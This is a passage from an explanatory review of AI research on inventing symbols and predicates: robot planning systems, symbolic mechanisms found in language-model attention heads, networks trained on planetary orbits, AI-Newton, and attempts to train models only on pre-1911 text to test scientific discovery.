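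In the kitchen, one vocabulary that SkillWrapper learned has nine predicates, eight of which closely match the eight the expert wrote. GPT-5's training data presumably included a great deal about kitchens, so these concepts were not new, but the robot's experience determined which ones entered the symbolic model. The two-armed robot shows more clearly how a skill determines what a symbol needs to represent. It could pick up a knife from its holder but not from the table. The expert's precondition for this skill was that the knife is upright, and GPT-5's was that it is inside a container. In this setting, both preconditions identify the same states in which the skill can be used.

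On the one-armed robot, SkillWrapper solved about three quarters of the problems in the settings where it had learned, compared with two thirds for the expert's operators. With five problems and three runs, the difference is only one or two solutions. Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may interpret predicates more reliably when it has worded them itself.

### Other ways to invent predicates

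In SkillWrapper, GPT-5 both proposes the predicates and decides when they hold. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents UniPred, a system that separates these two jobs. A language model, GPT-4o by default, guesses how each skill affects a possible predicate. For example, "the hand is empty" should become false after the robot picks something up, become true after it puts the object down, and stay the same while it pushes a box. UniPred then trains a small neural network to detect when the predicate holds, using recorded demonstrations and the guessed pattern of changes instead of hand-labeled images. If the network cannot fit the pattern, the guess was probably wrong, and the language model receives the training error and tries again.

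UniPred planned successfully from real images in 92% of unseen table-cleaning tasks and 98% of unseen tasks that involved retrieving objects from clutter. Pix2Pred, which relies on a vision-language model to judge the images, succeeded in 33% and 18%, even when the researchers gave it the right predicates. Removing the names of skills and known predicates from UniPred's prompts hardly changed its success on unseen simulated tasks (91.9% instead of 92.3%), but learning took more than five hours instead of about one and a half. The names therefore mainly made the search faster. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the predicates are still "inherently constrained by human prior knowledge", which enters through the demonstrations and the pretrained models. They leave the discovery of less intuitive abstractions to future work.

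*Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses no language model. The agent keeps a set of logical rules that predict what will happen next in a game. If something changes that the rules did not predict, the agent builds new rules from templates and invents intermediate predicates where it needs them. If a predicted change does not happen, it removes the rules that predicted it.

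In a game about crossing lava, the agent had 43 rules after 23 steps, and 28 of them defined invented predicates. One predicate, which the program named *p*2 and the researchers interpret as "moving", appeared in the rules for both walking and dying. The agent first reached the goal on its second attempt, while PPO, a standard method for training neural networks by trial and error, needed 129. This comparison gives the logical agent an advantage because it started with hand-made predicates for the game, and the researchers say a logic-based learner should be expected to do better on such grids. The learned rules also worked on a larger grid without further training.

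TheoryCoder-2, which Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, also plays grid games. It uses GPT-4o to write operators, such as "move to", and short programs that check whether each predicate holds, and it keeps the operators for later games. Over 13 tasks it used about 122,000 tokens, compared with 268,000 when it started afresh each time and 157,000 for o4-mini, a reasoning model that planned the moves directly. In three levels that combined earlier skills, it used about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens per level instead of roughly 45,000. It solved two of these levels, and no competing system solved both.

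Before it starts, TheoryCoder-2 receives a few very simple example operators, such as "eat", which requires that something is "not eaten" and makes it "eaten". The examples are unrelated to the games, but Ahmed and colleagues call them crucial for getting abstractions that are "neither too granular nor too coarse". Newer models may need less of this help than GPT-4o did.

The notation also mattered, as it did for AM. When the game represented doors as either "open_door" or "closed_door", the system wrote faulty checks, some of which assumed that an open door would vanish from the list of objects. The checks were consistently correct after the researchers represented a door as one object that could be closed or locked.

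### What people still supply

| System | Actions | Form of the observations | Other input from people | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWrapper | Fixed skills with names and object types | Camera images and a success signal | Descriptions of the robot and scene | GPT-5 |
| UniPred, on real robots | Fixed skills, some learned from demonstrations | Images cropped by an object detector | 20 demonstrations per domain, divided into actions by hand; predicates for goals and fixed properties | GPT-4o and an image encoder |
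| Crespo-Fernández and colleagues | Moves in the game | Facts stated in given predicates | Rule templates and predicate types | None |
| TheoryCoder-2 | Moves in the game | A text description of objects | Goal description, example operators and an ordered series of games | GPT-4o |

All four systems form predicates that people did not list for them, but they start with a fixed set of actions. In the two robot systems, providing these actions is a substantial human contribution, because the robot's skills determine which predicates are worth having. SkillWrapper needed no practice tasks, but people had already chosen pouring, wiping and stacking as its robot's skills.

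Konidaris proposed a loop that would let a robot develop its skills as well. The robot would learn some skills, derive symbols from them, and then look for more skills in the simpler world those symbols describe. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) connected the 2018 method for deriving symbols to GRAIL, a robot architecture that discovers its own goals and learns skills to reach them. People still designed the goal search, but they did not have to provide finished skills. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a system that learns both its symbols and its skills from raw demonstrations, which someone has to provide.

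## Variables that appear inside trained neural networks

A planning robot's software stores its predicates as text that a person can read. A neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, so if it uses variables, researchers have to look for them in the activity those numbers produce.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for the pattern A-B-A. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who built SkillWrapper.) They gave language models two complete examples and a third with its last word missing, which the model had to supply. Half of the problems followed A-B-A and half A-B-B. The "words" were random tokens such as "iac" and "ilege", so associations between real words could not help. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, answered 95% of the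 problems correctly. In 1999, psychologists used the same kind of pattern to argue that seven-month-old infants process symbols.

### What an attention head does

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, here called the token's state, and updates these states layer by layer. Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads, which move information from one token to another.

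For each token *i*, a head computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v* from the token's state. It then produces a mixture of the values of that token and the earlier ones:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij} \propto e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j}$$

The weight *w* is large when the query of token *i* matches the key of token *j*. The queries and keys therefore determine which tokens the head reads from, while the values determine what it passes on. If the queries and keys identify words but the values record only positions, the head can detect that the third word matches the first and pass on "same as position 1" without passing on the word itself.

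### From words to roles and back

Yang and colleagues found three kinds of head that work in sequence. Take the earlier example, "dog cat dog", "red blue red", "moon river".

In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* turn words into roles. When such a head processes the second "dog", it attends to the first "dog" and picks up that word's position in the example. It does the same at the second "red", so the second "dog" and the second "red" both carry the role A. In "cat dog dog", the head would attend to the second word instead and give the last word the role B.

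In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* predict the role of the next word. When the model has to produce a word after "river", these heads attend from "river" to the last word of each finished example. Both of those words have role A, so the heads predict that the next word will too.

*Retrieval heads*, in the later layers, turn the role back into a word. They find the word with role A in the unfinished example, "moon", and copy it to the output. A computer program does much the same when it looks up the value stored under a variable's name. The lookup works only if the model has already linked "moon" to role A, which researchers call binding.

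### Copying a state from one run into another

Yang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether these roles affect the model's answers. They copied an internal state from one run of the model into another and saw how the output changed.

They compared pairs of prompts like these:

- "dog cat dog", "red blue red", "moon river" (A-B-A)
- "cat dog dog", "blue red red", "river moon" (A-B-B)

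The correct answer in both runs is "moon", and the finished examples end in the same words, "dog" and "red", but those words play different roles. The researchers copied a head's output at "dog" and "red" from the second run into the first. If the head carries the words themselves, this should change nothing. If it carries their roles, the first run should now treat its examples as A-B-B and move towards "river", which neither run would have produced on its own.

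To measure the effect, they used the scores that a model gives to possible next words. With *f* for the scores before patching and *f*\* for those afterwards, the effect is

$$s = \big[f^*(\text{river}) - f^*(\text{moon})\big] - \big[f(\text{river}) - f(\text{moon})\big]$$

If "moon" led by 3 points before the patch and by 1 point afterwards, *s* is 2. A positive value means the model moved towards the predicted answer, though its final answer may still be the same.

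The effects appeared where the three-stage account predicts. Patching roles had an effect in early layers at the last word of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same but swapped the two words of the unfinished example. This had an effect in later layers. A fairly small share of the heads accounted for each effect.

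Switching heads off also showed that the model relies on the heads that scored highest for these roles to answer correctly. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero when the researchers removed those heads first. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had the same effect only once almost all of the model's heads were gone.

The roles are not perfectly abstract, since the heads' outputs also contain some information about the particular words. But part of each output does not depend on the words. A simple classifier trained on one set of words to tell A-B-A from A-B-B was still right more than 98% of the time on entirely different words.

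### Other models and other tasks

Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families. The Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 models answered almost perfectly when given ten examples, and all had the three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models, which are older and mostly smaller, did poorly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads. Yang and colleagues suggested that the mechanism may need a large enough model or enough training data.

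The same three stages also appeared in two harder tasks, one with letter strings, such as changing the last letter of "i j k" to get "i j l", and one with synonyms and antonyms. The models used many of the same heads for letter strings as for A-B-A, but rather different ones for word analogies, and the heads even differed between synonyms and antonyms. The models therefore seem to have several similar mechanisms rather than one general-purpose symbol processor. Behavioural tests are needed to find out how well the models still solve analogies when researchers alter the materials.

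Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, followed the three stages in three model families as the number of examples in the prompt grew. The mechanism already worked when the models were still answering badly. Patching between runs with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% with one example in the prompt and from 1% to 56% with none. Wessel concludes that the examples activate a mechanism already in the model's weights. If so, the variables formed during training, but it remains to be explained what in the training produced them.

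### Networks trained only on made-up sequences

Large models learn from so much text that it is hard to isolate what causes symbolic mechanisms to emerge in them. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, therefore trained small networks from scratch on only A-B-A and A-B-B sequences. (Webb also worked on the Llama study.) Each prompt contained one complete sequence and the first two tokens of another, and all the tokens were arbitrary. The standard network had the same design as the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and about 90 million parameters.

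This network developed three symbol abstraction heads in its first layer, but neither of the other two kinds. Instead, it applied the rule by rotation. The network's state can be pictured as a point in a space with many directions. The network stores the unfinished example's A token along one set of directions and its B token along another, and the last layers read the answer from a fixed set of directions. Depending on the rule, the middle layers either leave the space unchanged or rotate it so that the other token lies along the directions the last layers read. Li and Webb suspect that a network needs more varied rules, or more uncertainty about which rule applies, to develop the heads found in large models.

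They then measured how far each network relied on roles. They averaged the states at the third token over 1,000 A-B-A prompts to get a vector *e*<sub>A</sub>, and over 1,000 A-B-B prompts to get *e*<sub>B</sub>. In a new A-B-A prompt, they changed the state *z* of the third token at every layer:

$$z \;\leftarrow\; z - e_A + e_B$$

The prompt stayed the same. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts for which the network then gives exactly the answer the opposite rule requires. This measure is stricter than the score for Llama because the answer has to change, not just become less certain.

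| What Li and Webb varied | Less diverse training | More diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0%; 100 tokens: 5% | 500 tokens or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | All tokens: near 0% | No tokens: 98% |

The last row concerns role bias, where some tokens appear only as A in training and the others only as B. A network can then memorise each token's role without comparing tokens. Networks trained this way still scored close to 100% on ordinary test prompts. But when Li and Webb swapped the two groups at test time, networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those with a much larger vocabulary still answered correctly. The larger vocabulary apparently made learning the rule easier than memorising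 every token's role.

Some of the comparisons in the table are less clean than they look. Networks trained on only 200 examples could not solve new prompts at all, so their low flip rate shows only that they had memorised the training set. The ten rules were five-token patterns such as A-B-C-B-A, so pattern length changed along with the number of rules. The bias runs seem to have used a vocabulary of 100 and had a 98% flip rate without bias, but the vocabulary runs had a flip rate of only 5% at that size. The most likely explanation is that the two sets of runs were measured at different points in training, which turned out to matter a great deal.

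### Correct answers before variables

With a vocabulary of 50, the 12-layer network reached 95% accuracy while its flip rate was still zero. It was using simple statistics about the tokens, which also worked well enough on new prompts. The flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. Li and Webb compare this to "grokking", in which a network abruptly starts to generalise long after fitting its training data. With 500 tokens or more, accuracy and flip rate rose together.

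A far smaller network, with two layers and about half a million parameters, had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it became accurate. Li and Webb think it was too small to learn the statistical shortcut. A network of the same design as the smallest GPT-2 can form role variables if its training data are varied enough, and *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that a two-layer model can learn an abstract template. The GPT-2 models' poor results in the earlier study are therefore more likely due to their training than their size, although they had to learn English at the same time.

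Because of the delay, researchers cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a network uses variables. Two networks with the same accuracy may work differently, and a single network may change how it works later in training.

### Variables without attention

Attention seems well suited to forming variables because it compares tokens directly and separates the search for information from the information itself. People designed attention, so if variables depended on it, the designers would deserve part of the credit, as with AM's use of Lisp.

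Li and Webb removed the relevant features one at a time, using a vocabulary of 10,000. The flip rate stayed at 100% either when each position had its own weights or when queries, keys and values all had to be computed in the same way. When a small learned network replaced the direct comparison of queries and keys, the rate averaged about 90% and varied more between runs.

Li and Webb then removed attention altogether by using a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, in which each layer combines all of its inputs and passes the result to the next. It received the whole prompt as a single list of numbers. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it needed about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the standard network. Role bias lowered its flip rate just as it did for the standard network. Li and Webb conclude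 that varied data matter more than the network's design.

Nobody yet knows how the perceptron does this, and its flip rate is also harder to interpret. Li and Webb could change the third token's state alone in the standard network, which has a separate state for each token, but the perceptron has only one state for the whole prompt, so they had to change all of it. The results for both designs are also ambiguous, because the third token in these prompts has role A exactly when the rule is A-B-A. The vector that they swapped could therefore mean "this token is an A" or "the rule here is A-B-A". Either would be an abstraction, since the vector works for tokens that were not used to compute it, but only the first would be a variable attached to a token.

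A second task helps with this because it has no rule to identify. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" (the actual prompts used arbitrary tokens), the network has to answer "tall". It must keep track of which attribute belongs to which name, and the researchers looked for an internal label that each name shares with its attribute. When they swapped the labels, both the standard network and a perceptron switched to the other attribute every time. This result also depended on diversity. The standard network switched only 23% of the time with five tokens, and 44% of the time when every token was tied to one role.

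### Whether the symbols are inherited

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out that neural networks behave symbolically only after training on data that symbolic systems produced. Large language models learn from natural language, mathematics and computer code, and developers often use symbolic programs to check the models' answers during later training. The smaller networks in this research learn from formal languages that researchers invented. Griffiths and colleagues therefore argue that symbols are a good description of the problem these networks solve, even if the networks' internal processing is only approximately symbolic. Webb also co-wrote this paper, so this argument and the two experiments do not come from independent groups.

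By this argument, Llama may have learned its variables from structure that people put into its training text. Because the test sequences used random tokens, Llama could not have memorised them, but it could still have learned to track roles from text, where names recur in stories and variables recur in code.

Li and Webb trained their networks without any sentences or code, so human language is not necessary for this kind of variable. However, a program generated the training sequences by choosing one token for A and another for B and writing them out in a fixed order. That program is a small symbolic system with variables, and people wrote it. People also divided the input into separate tokens and supplied the correct answer to every training prompt. The argument of Griffiths and colleagues therefore still technically holds, but a network can inherit very little from human symbolic systems.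 The correct answers were always tokens, never roles, so the networks had to form the roles themselves.

The flip rates also show that people still had to supply data in which a variable was the easiest solution, though they did not have to supply the variable itself. The same network, learning the same two rules, either formed variables early or relied on a shortcut for a long time, depending on how varied its examples were.

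A stronger test would use data that no symbolic system produced, such as video or observed orbits. Griffiths and colleagues report that networks trained on video from head-mounted cameras, or on as much language as a child hears, do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. They leave open whether networks need extensive experience with symbolic systems to develop these abilities. Children also get some of this experience, but far less. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that a person learns language from 10 million to 100 million words, while large models train on trillions of tokens, at least 10,000 times as many.

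### Whether designers should build symbols in

Gary Marcus, who led the 1999 infant study, has long argued that neural networks need symbolic parts that people design. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) recommend combining networks with explicit components such as logic solvers, stores of expert knowledge and proof checkers. For instance, a language model asked for the distance from Chicago to Tokyo may get it wrong, but a system that translates the question into a database query will probably get it right. They also argue that networks need too much data, cope badly with unfamiliar situations, cannot easily explain their answers and may break rules they are supposed to follow. They cite studies from 2022 to 2025 in which language models failed at planning and carrying out long procedures. They consider a separate solver unavoidable because logical reasoning requires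 a system to substitute one symbol for another reliably.

Yang and colleagues found a mechanism for this kind of substitution, which Belle and Marcus do not discuss. The two positions are partly compatible, because a mechanism that handles three-word patterns may still fail over hundreds of steps, particularly if its variables retain traces of the words that fill them.

*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, an essay in defence of neural networks, takes the opposite view. It describes formal symbol manipulation as a skill that people learn with effort, and cites professional mathematicians' errors as evidence that human thought is not based on formal logic. People write equations because this turns a hard inference into a series of easy ones. On this view, a network can use symbol systems as external tools in the same way and, with practice, learn to do some of the work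 internally.

The essay's main evidence comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system that reasoned in the formal language of the proof checker Lean reached the silver-medal standard. In 2025, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached the gold-medal standard. General-purpose language models have since refuted mathematical conjectures that had been open for 80 years or more, which makes the failures Belle and Marcus cite seem outdated. But the olympiad comparison does not isolate the effect of removing Lean, because the second system also benefited from a year of other improvements.

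Part of this dispute is about labels. Belle and Marcus count a language model that runs code as neuro-symbolic, while the essay describes the same model as a neural network using a tool. The more substantive disagreement is about whether networks need built-in symbolic parts to reason with variables at all. Li and Webb's perceptron is a counterexample to the claim that they do, though a very simple one. Belle and Marcus have a stronger case where an answer must be guaranteed correct. A working proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, and measuring a network's internal variables cannot provide that guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the symbolic part has final control over the output because, as Belle and Marcus acknowledge, a network trained to follow logical rules may still break them.

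Built-in parts also require more human work, because someone has to design the solver's language and express each problem in it. For the 2024 olympiad system, people translated the problems into Lean by hand.

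## Finding physical laws and concepts from data

Astronomers could predict where the planets would be long before anyone knew why they moved as they did. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse, which was enough to forecast its position. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force:

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Unlike Kepler's ellipses, this symbolic model also covers falling apples and tides. A machine could therefore predict orbits as well as Kepler did without anything like Newton's law, just as a network can answer correctly before it forms role variables.

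### One orbit, two laws

Sometimes the data fit more than one law, so the correct one cannot be identified from them. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity with a spring-like force that grows with distance. In suitable units, both forces produce an acceleration of 1 at distance 1. A planet that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 follows the same circle at the same speed under either law, so even an endless, perfect recording of its orbit would fit both.

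A different experiment distinguishes the two laws. If the planet starts at rest at distance 2, gravity gives it an acceleration of 1/2² = 1/4, while the spring-like force gives it an acceleration of 2. After 0.4 units of time, the planet is at distance 1.98 under gravity and 1.84 under the spring-like force.

Yuan and Liu prove a general version of this for a suitably bounded set of candidate laws. A learner can recover the right law to any desired accuracy exactly when every pair of different laws in the set can be told apart by at least one available experiment. The people who choose the experiments therefore determine which laws a machine could find.

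### A network trained on orbits

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They trained a 109-million-parameter network, built like a language model, to predict the next position.

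The network's *R*² on new solar systems was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A high score is somewhat easy to get because many planets move little between observations. But the network also did much better than a baseline that repeated the last position, and it could generate long, accurate orbits.

Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network generalizes to new tasks. In Newton's mechanics, what happens next depends only on the system's state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They made up quantities that depend only on the state, trained the network a little further on 100 examples of one quantity, and had it predict that quantity for other orbits. Many different rules fit so few examples, so the network's predictions indicate which orbits it treats as alike. Across 100 such datasets, the network often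 gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

Force is also a function of the state. The researchers trained the network further on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to look for a formula that fit the network's predictions. People choose the building blocks for this search. Here they were addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponentials and inverses, with at most 20 parts per formula. Without its constant, Newton's law of gravitation needs only eight parts: *m*₁, *m*₂, *r* twice, three multiplications and an inverse.

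The search returned a different formula for each of five random samples:

| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. Symbolic regression was not at fault, because it recovered Newton's law from all five samples when Vafa and colleagues replaced the network with a simple program that looked up the two most similar known states. The odd formulas show only that the network's force predictions followed no single law. They are probably not laws stored in the network, because symbolic regression returns its best fit to any numbers, including badly wrong ones.

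Three language models from 2025 also mostly did poorly on a smaller version of the force task. They received a planet's coordinates and 10 of 450 force values, with no hint that the values were forces. Newton's law presumably appeared many times in the training data of all three, but they did not reliably apply it to unlabelled numbers.

### Did the test erase the law?

Further training changes the network it is meant to test. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) and argue that further training destroyed what the network had learned. They left a trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe, which estimates the force from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. The correlation was 0.45 for a probe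 that used only the raw coordinates and 0.05 for a network after further training.

Internò and colleagues blame the data used in the further training, in which every star had the same mass. With so little variety, the network lost information about speed and distance but kept information about mass. This may explain the poor results for our solar system, which has only one star. It explains the five formulas less well, because Vafa and colleagues report sampling star masses between 0.5 and 5 times the sun's for that experiment.

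Symbolic regression on the probe's estimates gave 1/*r*² plus a term that depended on distance and one of the masses. This only partly matches Newton's law, in which 1/*r*² is multiplied by both masses.

Internò and colleagues do not report a causal test, such as changing the force signal to see whether the predicted orbit changes. The two sets of results are compatible, because a network may carry information about force at each point of an orbit without relying on it when learning something new.

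### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause of the failure in Vafa and colleagues' training setup. With 7,000 separate bins, a network starts with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, so it has to learn the geometry of space from data. The original network had learned only a rough version of this geometry, in which the points of a circular orbit fell into four fuzzy clusters.

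Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain coordinates instead. They also added small random errors to the past positions during training, which taught the networks to recover from errors in their own predictions. Without this added noise, small prediction errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away.

The repaired networks forecast well, but at first they encoded the shape of the orbit, as in Kepler's laws, better than the force, as in Newton's. When a network was given 100 past positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of 0.998) and the force less precisely (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two positions, probes recovered the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

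Two positions are enough because of how motion works. For a short time step Δ*t* and an acceleration *a*,

$$x_{\text{next}} \approx 2x_{\text{now}} - x_{\text{before}} + a\,\Delta t^2$$

A planet that has just moved from 5 to 8 would reach 11 if nothing pulled on it. If it reaches only 10.9, the acceleration accounts for the missing 0.1. A network given only two positions has little of the planet's path to extrapolate from, so it has to calculate the acceleration from the planet's position.

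The networks with the longer context made better forecasts, so choosing between the two kinds by forecast accuracy would have favored the networks with ellipses over those with more precise forces.

Liu and colleagues present the two-position limit as a general assumption that the future depends on the immediate past, but two is the right number because of the form of Newton's equations, which the researchers already knew. The sun also had the same mass and position in every example, so the networks could not learn how force depends on mass. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, their probes work only if people know what to look for, and the networks never produce an equation.

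In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) supplied more of the physics directly by training networks to predict both orbits and angular momentum, which stays constant along each orbit. Over five training runs, adding angular momentum cut the average squared error of the orbit forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14, in units based on the distance from the Earth to the sun. But people had to supply the concept of angular momentum and calculate its values.

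A different change improved force predictions the most. Christou and colleagues gave a network positions relative to the star and trained it to predict how its own internal state would change as the planet moved. They then trained it further on a few true forces. The average agreement between predicted and true directions rose from 0.34 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. This comparison rests on one training run per design, and 0.54 is still far below the 1 that a correct force law would score. Another design, which calculated with the distances between pairs of bodies, made the most accurate forecasts on ordinary test orbits.

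Researchers can recover Newton's law of gravitation more easily if they build more structure into the model. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) points to graph networks, which represent each body and each force between two bodies separately. Vafa and colleagues cite a graph network from 2023 that yielded the law, but its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. The review also warns that overly rigid assumptions can hide the effect researchers hope to find.

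### AI-Newton

Unlike a general-purpose network, the system in *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) writes its concepts and laws as formulas from the start, so nobody has to search its internals for them.

AI-Newton begins with coordinates, distances, spring lengths and time, but no concept of velocity, mass, force or energy. Its data come from 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes, and the measurements include random errors. The experiments range from a single freely moving ball to four balls joined by four springs.

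In each trial, AI-Newton picks one experiment and a few concepts, favouring those that have recently been useful or that it has rarely tried. Early on, a time limit restricts it to simple experiments. It searches for combinations of the concepts that stay constant throughout the experiment or always equal zero, and it discards any that follow from laws it already has. It adds constant quantities to its concepts and treats a law as general if it also holds in several other experiments.

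It defined velocity as the rate at which position changes. It defined a ball's mass through an experiment, as the amount a standard spring stretches when the ball hangs from it.

When a general law fails in a new experiment, AI-Newton tries to repair it by adding a term. It found that the total of *mv*² (mass times speed squared) stays constant in collisions between balls, but not for a ball on a spring. If the mass and the spring's stiffness *k* are both 1, the speed might fall from 5 to 4 to 3 as the stretch *s* grows from 0 to 3 to 4, so *mv*² falls from 25 to 16 to 9. Adding *ks*², which is 0, then 9, then 16, brings the total back to 25 each time. The added term is twice the spring's elastic energy, just as *mv*² is twice the ball's kinetic energy. With further terms for gravity, AI-Newton arrived at the conservation of energy.

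It reached Newton's second law in a similar way, and also found the law of gravitation. With a limit of 1,200 trials, it formed about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average. The general laws apply across experiments. For instance, the second law yields the long equation for a ball attached to a spring on a slope, which would be hard to find by direct search.

Fang and colleagues describe the system as having no prior physical knowledge. It did have to form every named concept beyond the basic measurements, but people supplied much of the form that its answers could take:

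- The permitted operations were arithmetic, whole-number powers and derivatives, including a specially designed one that turns energy into force.
- The search used formula templates. One of them, α*xy*² + β*zw*², is exactly the form of the energy of a ball on a spring, if *x* is mass, *y* speed, *z* stiffness and *w* stretch.
- One ready-made type of concept was a fixed property of an object, measured in a particular experiment and, if necessary, against a standard object. Mass is such a property.
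- The forces were those of springs and gravity, which conserve energy. Friction would have made the conservation law much harder to find.

The templates helped AI-Newton much as Lisp helped AM. The choice of individual experiments mattered less. When Fang and colleagues removed some at random, AI-Newton still found the important laws, though the time it needed changed.

In some runs, AI-Newton defined mass by how quickly a ball oscillates on a spring (inertial mass) instead of by how far the ball stretches the spring (gravitational mass). AI-Newton can detect that the two always agree, and it then keeps one definition and drops the other as redundant. Albert Einstein used the same agreement as a clue in developing general relativity, a new theory of gravity.

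AI-Newton's designers already knew the laws it was looking for. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a set of tests for language models, uses invented worlds instead. In one world, gravity weakens as 1/*r* and a constant force pushes everything north. One agent correctly found the 1/*r* law, which it justified with the textbook theory of gravity in two dimensions. It missed the northward push, which no textbook would have led it to expect, and its explanation scored 4 out of 10.

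### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training "an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911" to see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities.

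The system would learn from physics texts written before the cut-off, which include special relativity, published by Einstein in 1905, and the 1907 argument that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Success would therefore show that a machine can form a major new theory from symbols that people had already developed, as Einstein did, but not that it can do so without them.

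Nobody has yet reported that a model trained only on text from before a historical cut-off derived general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a report in *Nature*, describes two related attempts. In one, Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed and imitated the language of old physics texts.

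Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which contains much of the insight the model was supposed to reach. The article mentions no scoring rule. Answers are judged by how closely they resemble the later theory, and a reader who knows that theory can easily read it into a vague sentence.

In the other attempt, Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on text from before 1930, but it could correctly answer some questions about the 1950s. Later knowledge is hard to keep out because historical documents sometimes carry the wrong date, and digitisation introduces further errors. In a test about relativity, a modern preface to an old physics book could be enough to reveal the answer.

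One check for leaks is to compare how well a model predicts text from before and after its cut-off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures this in bits per byte, where a lower number means better prediction. TypewriterLM, a model with a 1913 cut-off, scored 1.24 on earlier text and 1.60 on later text. The gap suggests its training data contained little later text, but an average over so much text would not reveal a few leaked pages.

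The gap can also have other causes. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a classical Chinese model on year-by-year histories spanning its 1840 cut-off. The model predicted the text about later years less well, but so did other models of older text, including one whose training collection contained the test work.

The failures so far are weak evidence about what a larger model could do. The historical models compared in *A Language Model from 1913* have 340 million to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The strongest models can't be tested this way because their training data includes relativity, and there may not be enough text from before 1911 to train an equally strong one.

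*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models are limited by their inability to perform abduction, which means proposing a new explanation, and not by their size. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, contrasts abduction with deduction, which derives consequences from premises, and induction, which generalises from many cases. Einstein had too few observations for induction, and deduction cannot supply its own premises. Zahavy therefore concludes that a language model might work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with them.

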